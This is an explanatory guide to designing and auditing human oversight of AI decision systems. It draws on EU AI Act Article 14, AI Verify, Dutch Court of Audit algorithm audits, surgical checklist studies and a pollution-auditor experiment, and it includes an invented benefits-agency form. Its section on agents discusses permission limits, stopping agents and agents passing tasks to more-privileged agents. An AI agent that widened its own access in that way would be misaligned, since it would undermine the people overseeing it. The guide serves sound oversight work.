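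The aim of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A form could therefore include "Which harms is the overseer supposed to prevent?" and "Which misuse does the provider expect?" For the agency, one harm is a family losing its income because of a mistaken flag. A foreseeable misuse is officials treating a flag as proof of fraud.

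Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. An auditor could therefore ask the provider for its list of measures left to the deployer, and ask the deploying agency for the date it put each one into practice. Comparing the two lists would reveal any measure that each organisation had assumed was the other's job.

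Paragraph 4 has the most material. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, show what happens when somebody turns these directly into checklist items. One of their examples begins "There is a stop button", and another is a statement that the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much. They warn that such items are efficient but may lead people to assume that oversight works without ensuring it. More factual versions for the agency would be:

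- For point (a), on understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it: "Which kinds of claim does the system most often flag by mistake?" An auditor can put this to several officials and compare their answers with the company's test results.
- For point (b), on staying aware of automation bias: "When did each official last work through a case that the system got wrong?" AESIA suggests a test mode that produces deliberate errors, which would also show whether officials notice them.
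- For point (c), on interpreting the output correctly: "What does a score of 80 mean?" Some officials may take it for an 80% chance of fraud when it is only a ranking.
- For point (d), on the freedom to ignore, override or reverse an output: "After an official dismisses a flag, which later steps can bring it back?"
- For point (e), on intervening or stopping the system in a safe state: "Which control stops the system, and where do unfinished claims go?" These need separate boxes.

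Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The agency's system falls outside this paragraph, but the agency could require similar verification for decisions to stop a family's whole income. The checklist item should then cover whether the second official saw the first one's conclusion, since countersigning a colleague's decision isn't separate verification.

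Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14(4) as a loose collection of requirements at very different levels of detail. A stop button is a specific requirement, but understanding a system's limitations is open to many interpretations. They also point out that the paragraph covers the system's output but not its input. An official who interprets a score correctly may still miss that the software read someone else's payslip. The text contains little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. Article 26(2) partly fills the gap by requiring deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But a designer who worked only from Article 14 would leave out who approved the use, what happens to staff who override the system, who can change the threshold and how a claimant gets a decision reversed.

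Official guidance mostly suggests paperwork as evidence. AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, ends with a list of 32 kinds of documents and manuals for human oversight. For stopping the system, it lists a manual that describes the mechanism or procedure. An agency could therefore have all 32 without ever having tried to stop the system.

### A template that covers more than one overseer

The questions so far mostly concern one official and one flag. Gaube and colleagues offer a broader template, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar. Its task layer covers the work, the AI system, the people doing the work and their organisation. Its oversight layer covers the purpose of oversight, the technology that supports it, the overseers and their organisation. The last part describes how overseers repeatedly monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

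Respondents complete the oversight part for up to three groups. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs, as the agency's officials do. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the model changed. At the agency, this might be an analyst working with the company's engineers. Compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. The division helps because an official who handles 250 claims may not notice that the system is flagging one neighbourhood far more often than the rest, while someone who can see all 1,000 might.

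For each group, the template has separate fields for the overseers' abilities, authority, responsibility and intentions. Authority means decision-making power, such as the ability to halt the system. The framework also separates whether overseers are able to act from whether an intervention is feasible, which depends on factors such as cost, effort and risk. For example, a supervisor may have permission to stop a system on the day benefits are due, but stopping it would delay thousands of payments.

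The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds revealed that two formally appointed overseers might each leave a problem to the other. However, the completed hiring example has no entry for the overseers' authority. Readers can infer from the list of interventions that both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the AI evaluation, but not who may restart it or who prevails if they disagree. The instructions allow users to skip points, and the researchers deliberately left differences between the examples. An audit form should make the authority field compulsory.

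The air traffic example is much fuller. Controllers and supervisors can override recommendations immediately and disable malfunctioning systems, and compliance staff can suspend systems or individuals. Stopping the system doesn't stop aircraft in flight, so many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. The researchers concluded that the template supported structured reflection and clarified responsibilities in all four cases. Because they were testing their own design, this is evidence that people can complete the template, but it doesn't establish that doing so improves oversight.

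### AI Verify's nine oversight items

The AI Verify Foundation's form has nine items under human agency and oversight:

| Item | What the organisation does | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1.1 | Keeps reviewers separate from the people who train and deploy models | A strategy for independent oversight |
| 10.2.1 | Guides staff in documenting models and decision criteria | The documentation procedure |
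| 10.2.2 | Organises information by the needs of each role | Documents on the data management system |
| 10.3.1 | Defines the human's role | A procedure manual |
| 10.3.2 | Considers sending uncertain cases to a person, and monitors overrides | Notes on the design, and instances of overrides |
| 10.3.3 | Detects inputs unlike the training data | Documents on the detection mechanism |
| 10.4.1 | Reviews performance, explainability and fairness before launch | The review procedure |
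| 10.5.1 | Tests the system again at intervals or after major changes | A schedule and a process for testing |
| 10.6.1 | Declares where AI complements or replaces the human | The declaration |

An organisation could meet nearly all of these items with documents written before anyone used the system. The exception is item 10.3.2, which calls for actual instances of people overriding the system. But its wording on overrides mentions only generative AI, so the benefits agency, which uses a simple scoring model, might reasonably think this part doesn't apply.

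The introduction to these items states that people should be able to override the system when it produces a negative outcome, but none of the nine requires anyone to demonstrate that they can stop it. Two items under accountability come closer. Item 9.4.1 requires a manual for deactivating the model, which should consider data security and how far users depend on the model. Item 9.6.1 covers which roles have permission to perform particular actions, including changing the access rules themselves. An organisation could satisfy both items and still be unable to stop the system in an emergency because the only employee with the right password is away.

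A designer who adopts this form could fix the problem by adding one question: "On what date did someone last stop the system, in live use or in a drill?" The evidence would be a record of who stopped it, how long it took and what happened to the work in progress. This takes more work than attaching a manual, and stopping a live system can do harm, so most organisations would want to use a test copy. A drill on a copy is still much better evidence than a description of the procedure, provided the copy has the same controls and permissions as the live system.

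### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions and chooses many of them itself. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its flagging system with an agent that reads each suspicious claim, requests records from employers, writes to the claimant and suspends the payment. An official would no longer have a single output to accept or refuse.

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that reviewing outputs is inadequate for such systems because people made the important choices earlier, when they set the goals and constraints. In a hypothetical example, a city lets an AI platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and police patrols increase where recorded crime is high, which produces more recorded crime. No single decision is clearly wrong, so an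 official who approves them one by one has nothing obvious to reject. Santoro proposes that officials set limits in advance, including on what the system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act alone.

Auditors have good reason to ask who sets an agent's goals. At a benefits agency, an agent told to recover as much money as possible would treat doubtful claims differently from one told to correct all errors, including underpayments. But limits set in advance can't replace review of individual cases. No general rule about goals would catch a mistaken identity, though it may be obvious to anyone who reads the file.

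A form should therefore establish which actions need prior approval. Requiring it for every action is rarely practical. If the agent takes 12 actions on each of 1,000 claims a month, officials must give 12,000 approvals, and their 200 hours allow one minute for each. If only the letter to the claimant and the suspension of payment need approval, they have six minutes for each. The agent can reasonably read a file the agency already holds without approval, but a letter accusing someone of fraud should be approved first because it can't be taken back once sent. The form should also record what the official sees when approving a letter. This should be the letter itself, because a summary written by the agent could leave out something important.

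The form should next ask what the agent's account has permission to do. An account that cannot suspend payments is a stronger safeguard than an instruction such as "do not suspend payments without approval." Good evidence would be an export of the account's permissions and a record of a test in which the agent tried a forbidden action and the payment system blocked it. The form should also ask who can widen the permissions, and whether the agent can create accounts or pass tasks to other agents that have more access than it does. Gaube and colleagues write that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, and that these systems may also need containment built before deployment. For those systems, the answers on permissions matter more than the answers on review.

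Stopping an agent can also make things worse. If someone halts it after it has suspended a payment but before it has written to the claimant, the family has no money and no letter explaining why, and the official who stopped it may not know that the claim exists. The requirement in Article 14(4)(e) for a halt in "a safe state" is useful because it draws attention to the consequences of stopping. AESIA similarly pairs immediate deactivation with a continuity plan for restoring the process the system supported.

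The agency could test this by stopping the agent at several points in a trial run and recording which actions it had completed, which it had left half done and which post had to finish or reverse them. It should also check whether tasks already handed to other software continue after the stop. For suspended payments, a safe state might be to resume payment automatically until an official has looked at the claim. The agency would lose some money that way, and its director should decide in advance whether to accept the loss.

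### One page for the benefits agency

The following page goes back to the original flagging system. All the answers are invented.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which post approved this use of the system? | Senior management. | The director of benefits, on 3 March, for version 2.1 and only to choose claims for review. Signed decision attached. |
| Which posts can dismiss a flag without anyone's approval? | Officials have full discretion. | All four claims officials. They dismissed 300 flags last month, and nobody reinstated any. Log attached. |
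| Which posts can suspend the system? | The software has a stop function. | The operations manager and one deputy. Rota and account permissions attached. |
| When did someone last stop it? | This has never been necessary. | On 12 May, in a drill. It took six minutes, and 11 unfinished claims went to the manual queue. |
| Which post can end the agency's use of it? | The contract covers this. | The director, with 30 days' notice. Staff selected claims by hand for a week in April to check that they could. |
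| What does an official see before deciding? | All relevant information. | The claim, its documents, the score and the reasons for it. Reconstructed screen for one June claim attached. |
| How many minutes does an official have per flagged claim? | Sufficient time. | 12 on average, from 200 staff hours for 1,000 claims. Rota attached. |
| What training have officials had on the system's errors? | Everyone has completed the course. | Half a day on 20 past claims, eight with mistaken flags. Material and results attached. |
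| Which targets do officials work to? | None that affect their judgement. | 25 claims a day, flagged or not. Appraisals ignore the number of dismissals. Appraisal form attached. |
| Which extra steps does dismissing a flag require? | Staff know they can use their judgement. | A written reason of at least 50 words. Upholding a flag takes one click. |
| Who can change the score at which the system flags a claim? | The supplier manages the settings. | Two of the company's engineers. The agency noticed the last change only when its workload rose. |
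| Who can restore a claimant's payment? | Claimants can use the complaints page. | The appeals officer named in every letter. Fourteen claimants got payments back last quarter, after a median of four days. |

A strong answer is specific enough to check, and it may contain bad news. The answer about extra steps shows that officials have a reason to uphold flags they doubt, and the answer about the flagging score shows that the agency doesn't control how many claims it has to review. Both arrangements are poor, but a manager who reports them has served claimants better than one who writes "Staff know they can use their judgement". The form's designer should make sure that candid answers don't automatically earn a worse result than vague ones.

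Some of the weak answers, such as the claim that officials have sufficient time, may be true. But a reader can't tell, and neither can the manager who wrote the answer unless someone has calculated how much time officials have for each case.

Not every system needs the whole page. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and allows a lighter approach where it is lower. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them. If the benefits agency also used AI to sort its incoming post, it could reasonably ask only who approved the tool, who can switch it off and who finds letters it sends to the wrong department.

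## Checking the answers against evidence

The strong answers on the benefits agency's page are specific enough to check, but nobody has checked them yet. The manager wrote that officials dismissed 300 flags last month and that nobody reinstated any. To verify this, an auditor needs evidence that would be different if the answer were false, such as payment records. If a supervisor had quietly restored 50 of the flags, those records would show that up to 50 claimants were not paid. The procedure manual would not help, because it would be the same either way.

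### From the manual to the log

Many AI policies and contracts include a statement that a person reviews the system's outputs. An article on the legal commentary website Mondaq uses this statement to show that people apply the word "control", the auditors' term for a safeguard, to three different things: the stated safeguard, the mechanism that carries it out and the record that it operated.

The benefits agency's stated control is a line in its manual: "An official reviews every flagged claim before the agency acts on it." The line makes officials responsible for the review and gives a claimant's lawyer something to hold the agency to, but it can't prevent a payment from being stopped.

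The mechanism is whatever makes the line in the manual true on an ordinary working day. The software puts each flagged claim in a queue and keeps paying the claimant until an official enters a decision. The rota leaves 12 minutes per claim, and the official can open the documents and dismiss the flag without a supervisor's code. If the agency halved the staff, the review would get worse even though the manual hadn't changed.

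The record is the case log, which lists the official's name, the times, the decision and the reason. According to the article, a thoroughly documented process can still be ineffective. Officials may also review claims carefully without recording it, and then the agency can't show that they did.

The article proposes tracing a control through eight elements. One of them is the trigger, the event that brings a claim to an official, which is easy to miss in an audit of human review. If the software queues only flagged claims that score above 60 and processes the rest automatically, officials don't review every flagged claim, however well they review the ones in the queue.

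### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors examine a control in two steps. They first check whether its design is effective, meaning that it would do its job if people followed it. They then check its operating effectiveness, meaning whether people did follow it and it worked over a stated period.

An auditor can judge much of the design from documents alone. If officials review claims after the payment has stopped, the procedure can't prevent wrongful stops, even if the log of 1,000 reviews is perfect. It therefore makes sense to check the design first and sample the log only if the design could work.

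A good design can fail in operation. Imagine that two of the four officials were on leave in August and the operations manager switched on bulk approval to clear the backlog. In October an auditor follows one claim from flag to decision, a test called a walkthrough, and finds everything in order. The walkthrough shows that the mechanism exists and was working that day, but the August failure would appear only in the August records. Any answer about operating effectiveness therefore needs to state the period it covers, such as "from 1 January to 30 June", and the auditor has to draw evidence from the whole period.

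### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence for the question of whether officials really review flagged claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the manager | What the manager believes or is willing to put in writing | The manager may be mistaken, out of date or hopeful |
| Policy document | What the agency told staff to do, and from when | Staff may never have read it, or may have dropped the procedure |
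| Interview with officials | How they understand the job, and why they depart from the manual | People describe their best days, forget, or protect colleagues |
| Log | Who entered which decision and when, for every claim | An entry records a click, and several people may share one account |
| Observation | What an official opens and reads before deciding | People take more care when someone is watching, and the auditor sees few cases |
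| Repeated test | Whether the safeguard works each time someone tries it under known conditions | Test cases may be easier than real ones, and the result expires when the system changes |

The ranking reflects how hard it would be to make each kind of evidence look good if the reviews were poor. A manager can write a reassuring sentence in a minute. Keeping up an act in front of an observer for two days takes more effort, and a test of a payment hold shows whether it works regardless of what anyone would like to report.

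The ranking of evidence depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know why officials uphold flags they doubt would learn more from a frank interview than from a log of a million entries. A policy document is the best evidence of what the agency instructed staff to do, which a court may want to know after an accident.

Who selects the evidence also matters. A log the auditor exports is better evidence than six screenshots the manager picked, even though both count as "logs". Repeated tests work especially well for mechanical safeguards. The auditor could put ten invented claims through a copy of the system, check that no payment stops before an official decides, and repeat this after the company's next update. It is harder to test whether officials notice wrong flags, because the auditor has to plant errors.

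Two kinds of evidence are most useful when they conflict. If officials say in interviews that they spend about ten minutes on a claim, but the log shows a median of 40 seconds, then one of the two sources is wrong or officials are reading the files outside the software. The auditor can find out which by watching an official work for a morning.

Sometimes there is no evidence either way. A missing log doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the claims, so the auditor should write "not shown" and keep "failed" for cases where the evidence points to a failure. The agency has to fix something in both cases, but not the same thing.

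### How many cases to check

An auditor rarely has time to trace all 1,000 claims, so they draw a sample. Suppose they pick 25 at random and find that an official properly reviewed every one. The true failure rate might be zero, or it might be 5% and the sample happened to miss the bad cases.

The arithmetic for a clean sample is short. If the true failure rate is p, each randomly chosen case is fine with probability 1 − p, and all n cases are fine with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

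(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases checked, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would mean among 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
| 25 | 11% | 113 |
| 60 | 5% | 49 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit for all but the smallest samples. After 25 clean cases, the limit is about 11%, which means that a higher failure rate would have produced such a sample less than one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the failure rate. Halving the limit takes roughly twice as many cases, and only checking all 1,000 brings it to zero, so failures that are very rare but very serious need other methods.

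The formula depends on several assumptions, and audits often break them:

- The auditor chose the cases at random from a complete list. If the manager chose them, or if some flagged claims never reached the log, the limit doesn't apply. Taking all 25 from one Tuesday afternoon also breaks the assumption, since failures may cluster when staff are busy.
- The auditor recognises a failure on seeing one. If they would spot only half of the failures, 25 clean cases are compatible with a true rate of about 23%.
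- The auditor fixed the sample size in advance and kept every case. Replacing an awkward case because "the file was incomplete" removes the very failures the sample was meant to find.
- The sample covers the period in the conclusion. Cases from June provide no limit for August.

The formula also treats the list as very long compared with the sample. For a sample of 60 claims from a list of 1,000, this makes the limit slightly too high, which is safer than setting it too low.

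If the auditor finds a failure, the formula no longer holds and the limit goes up. One failure in 25 cases gives an upper limit of about 18%. One failure in 60 gives about 8%, which is lower than the 11% from 25 clean cases. A reader who sees "no exceptions found" in one report and "one exception found" in another can't tell which process is better without the sample sizes.

The auditor also has to say what counted as a failure. If they checked only whether each log entry had a name and a time, 60 cases without a failure suggest that at most about 5% of entries are incomplete, but they don't show how often an official decided without reading the file.

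### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked for the evidence behind the answers. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains how the auditors reached these results.

The Court wrote its assessment framework in 2021 because the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The framework has 63 questions, each paired with a risk: eight on governance and accountability, 24 on the model and data, 15 on privacy and 16 on IT management. Ethical principles are part of all four groups. One risk is that people gain improper access to the algorithm, and a matching question is whether the organisation changes access rights as soon as an employee leaves or moves to another job. Another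 question is whether the organisation has described roles and responsibilities and applied them in practice, so a single answer covers both a stated control and its operation.

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited each risk and to support the explanation with documents. They also held interviews and noted what they observed. At least two people assessed each algorithm before the whole team discussed the results. The auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the important elements.

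The organisations saw the assessments and could send more evidence, which changed at least one finding. The draft report stated that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, but the Court deleted the passage after the office showed that it had one.

| What the algorithm helps to do | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge medical fitness to drive | Driver testing office | Met the requirements |
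| Match traffic fines to vehicle owners | Central Judicial Collection Agency | Met the requirements |
| Send municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Met the requirements |
| Assess claims for pandemic business support | Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Award housing benefit | Benefits department of the tax administration | Failed, mainly on IT management |
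| Assess state pension applications | Social Insurance Bank | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Forecast where and when crime is likely | Police | Failed on several counts |
| Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Directorate-General for Migration | Failed on several counts |
| Check the quality of passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | Failed on several counts |

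The most common failure was in access control. Six organisations didn't know who had the right to change the algorithm, or whether access to it and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. The auditors did not report any unauthorised access, but they found that the organisations could not rule it out. The Court had seen similar IT problems across the government for years. A form with questions only about fairness and explainability would have missed much of what went wrong.

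Two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without recording proper safeguards. The National Office for Identity Data's contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, and the office couldn't see which variables the supplier's software used to judge passport photographs. It therefore couldn't check whether the software still worked properly, or whether it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

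Most of the organisations did not check their algorithms for bias. The auditors found no sign that six of the nine used variables such as nationality, but without checks on the results, they could not rule out unfair outcomes for particular groups. The police and the National Office for Identity Data also had not done a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy.

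Another finding was that organisations processing data in bulk often took the absence of error messages as a guarantee that the algorithm worked. If 1,000 claims go in and 990 come out, ten people's claims have disappeared, possibly without any warning from the software. Comparing the input with the output would reveal the loss.

The Central Judicial Collection Agency provides an example of adequate evidence. It gets names and addresses from the vehicle authority. It had a written agreement about the quality of that service and regularly monitored its availability, performance and disruptions. The auditors could therefore compare the agreed quality with a record of the service delivered.

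The Court chose algorithms with a large effect on people and a high risk of careless use, and warned against drawing conclusions about the whole government from them. The failure of six out of nine is therefore not an estimate of how many government algorithms would fail. The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what they saw during the interviews, so a pass is good evidence that safeguards existed but weaker evidence that they worked in every case.

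### How the organisations replied, and what came later

The state secretary for digitisation accepted the findings and asked internal experts whether the organisations could responsibly keep using the six algorithms. Based on their assessments, the state secretary judged the risks sufficiently under control for the time being. Several organisations disputed the Court's conclusions.

In a reply published by the Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), the National Office for Identity Data said it had already resolved the finding about checks on its supplier. It cited a procedure under which the supplier makes no changes without the office's knowledge, and said it had received no complaints. Describing a procedure doesn't show that it was followed, so an auditor would still want a list of past changes and the office's approval of each. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because someone whose photograph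 the software wrongly rejects will probably just have another one taken.

The dispute over the police's missing impact assessment was about the criterion, in this case which law to apply. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the responsible minister said the police had concluded that the law on police data did not require an assessment for this system, while the Court had applied the GDPR. Both sides agreed that no assessment existed, so more evidence could not have settled the matter. A form that named the criterion beside each item would at least have revealed the disagreement earlier.

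The minister asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks, according to an earlier set of answers in the Tweede Kamer. This would help future auditors, who can't distinguish an unrecorded check from one that never took place. The police later stopped using the system. The Algorithm Register's entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, gives 1 December 2025 as the start of the phase-out and attributes the decision to one of the police's regular evaluations.

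The Court has audited algorithms every year since 2022, usually three a year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work at the Court, report that weak governance tends to come with other problems. For example, an organisation that doesn't monitor an algorithm's performance often can't provide evidence that it has reduced risks in the model. They also report that organisations greatly improved their data processing documents after the audits, which is a real gain but doesn't establish that citizens received better decisions.

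A wider survey suggests that much evidence is still missing. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they used or had used. They said they had not assessed the risks of more than half. These figures are self-reported, and the Court noted that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

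In May 2026 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published its examination of iTrechter in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its yearly audit of the justice ministry. iTrechter is a police system that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and alerts officers to possibly suspicious vehicles. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. The system looks for patterns of behaviour called profiles. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for longer than a year.

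For the motorway team that the auditors studied, the police did not track what happened after an alert, so nobody could establish how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. The police had also not carried out the legally required data protection assessment. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of parliamentary questions with the Court's answers, adds that about half of the profiles the Court examined lacked an explicit justification of why the personal data were necessary. An auditor who had only counted the prosecutor's approvals would have missed this. Part of the software was so old that the police couldn't always demonstrate that standard security measures were in place. That finding counts as "not shown", but it doesn't prove a breach.

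### What surgeons' checklists show about ticked boxes

The Dutch audits show whether organisations had safeguards and could prove it, but they did not measure whether people fared better where the safeguards existed. Research on surgery has measured whether patients fare better when teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. Teams go through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

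*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications in hospital fell from 11% to 7%. The share of patients who received all six safety steps that the researchers tracked, such as timely antibiotics and a sponge count, rose from 34% to 57%.

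Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a much smaller effect in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They used health records from 101 hospitals to compare three months before each hospital adopted a checklist (109,341 procedures) with three months after (106,370 procedures). After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with a halving like the one in the eight hospitals.

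One explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Leape (2014) argued this in *The Checklist Conundrum*, an editorial published with the study, and also thought three months was too short for teams to change how they worked. The high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves.

*Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) had already shown how misleading such reports can be. Observers watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas and compared what they saw with the hospital's records for the part of the checklist before the first incision. According to the records, teams had completed it in every case. The observers never saw a team carry out all 13 checks, and the average was four. Nearly all teams confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, and nearly all dealt with antibiotics, but teams performed each of the other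 checks in fewer than 60% of cases.

An auditor who had sampled those 142 records would have found no missing ticks. The formula above gives an upper limit of about 2% for missing ticks, but the failure rate for the complete set of checks was 100%.

False ticks are not the only possible explanation for the gap between the two large studies. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, so other improvements over the same months could account for part of the gain, and staff who knew that researchers were collecting data may have taken more care. Ontario's hospitals also started with less room to improve. In the four higher-income hospitals among the eight, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance, while in the other four they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. The eight hospitals had also volunteered for a research project with local teams to introduce the checklist, whereas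 many in Ontario adopted theirs when the province was about to make them report on its use.

These explanations are compatible, and the three studies can't show how much each contributes. The Texas study covers only one hospital, so it makes Leape's explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for Ontario. Anyone can also defend a failed checklist by saying that people didn't really use it, so that claim is credible only if someone watched them work. The benefits agency could arrange this at little cost by having an auditor sit with the four officials for 40 flagged claims, note which documents they open before deciding, and compare the notes with the log.

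## Choosing who fills in the form and who checks it

The auditor who sits with the four officials could be a colleague from their agency, a consultant the agency hires for a month, or an inspector from the national audit office. Any of them could note which documents the officials open. But they have access to different records and know different things about the system, and the consultant may lose a client by reporting that officials uphold flags without reading the file.

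### Four arrangements

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The grades run from a team that reviews itself, through a second team in the same reporting line and an outside organisation that the audited body pays, to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who can enforce a right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms today are of the kind that the audited body pays for. For the benefits agency, the choices compare roughly like this:

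| Who checks | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Reasons to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own team | Everything the agency holds | Knows the system and its workarounds, but has the team's blind spots | Staff time | A bad answer reflects on the person giving it |
| Internal audit department | Nearly everything, if managers cooperate | Knows the agency, often less about machine learning | Salaries, spread over many audits | Has the same employer and may depend on its managers for a budget |
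| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Knows audit methods, but has to learn how benefits work | A fee for each audit | Wants the agency to hire it again |
| Public auditor or regulator | Whatever the law allows | Knows the law and similar agencies, but may lack technical staff | Public money | Has too little time, or accepted the system earlier |

The system's own team should fill in most of the form, whoever checks it. Its members know things an outsider might never think to ask about, such as the month the operations manager switched on bulk approval, and they can fix a fault on the day they find it. Each item should go to the person who does the work. For example, the officials who handle claims should answer the item on minutes per claim, because their manager may be wrong about how long each one takes.

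The case for internal audit is that the department can come back every month and read confidential files without a new contract, while keeping some distance from the people it examines. A little evidence from finance supports this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of one credit rating agency, in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Both teams had the same employer, so the difference may have come from how closely each worked with paying clients. By the same reasoning, the benefits agency's internal auditors should report to its board and not to the director who approved the flagging system.

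Outside auditors bring methods and comparisons from other clients. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes audits of the leading AI companies, warns that an auditor may think future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Defenders of outside auditors argue that an audit firm won't risk its reputation for a single fee, but if clients can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency may even bring in business.

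A public auditor doesn't depend on the agency for business and can often demand documents. The Netherlands Court of Audit could fail most of the algorithms it examined without losing a client. But it audits only a few each year, so most systems are never audited.

An agency can combine these arrangements, although a second checker adds less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose the agency's team misses a given fault with probability pA and a second checker misses it with probability pB. *Who Audits Whom* also allows for a correlation ρ between the two misses. The probability that both miss the fault is then:

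pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. The correlation could be high if both checkers rely on the same four pages of the manual, or if the second checker is an AI tool that runs on the same model as the system under audit.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

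Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when someone other than the audited plant picks and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when the full work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

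All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, which covered 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
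- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

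The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Auditors under the new rules still reported far more readings just below the limit than the repeat checks found.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that actual pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The size of the result depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reductions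 came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change mattered. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

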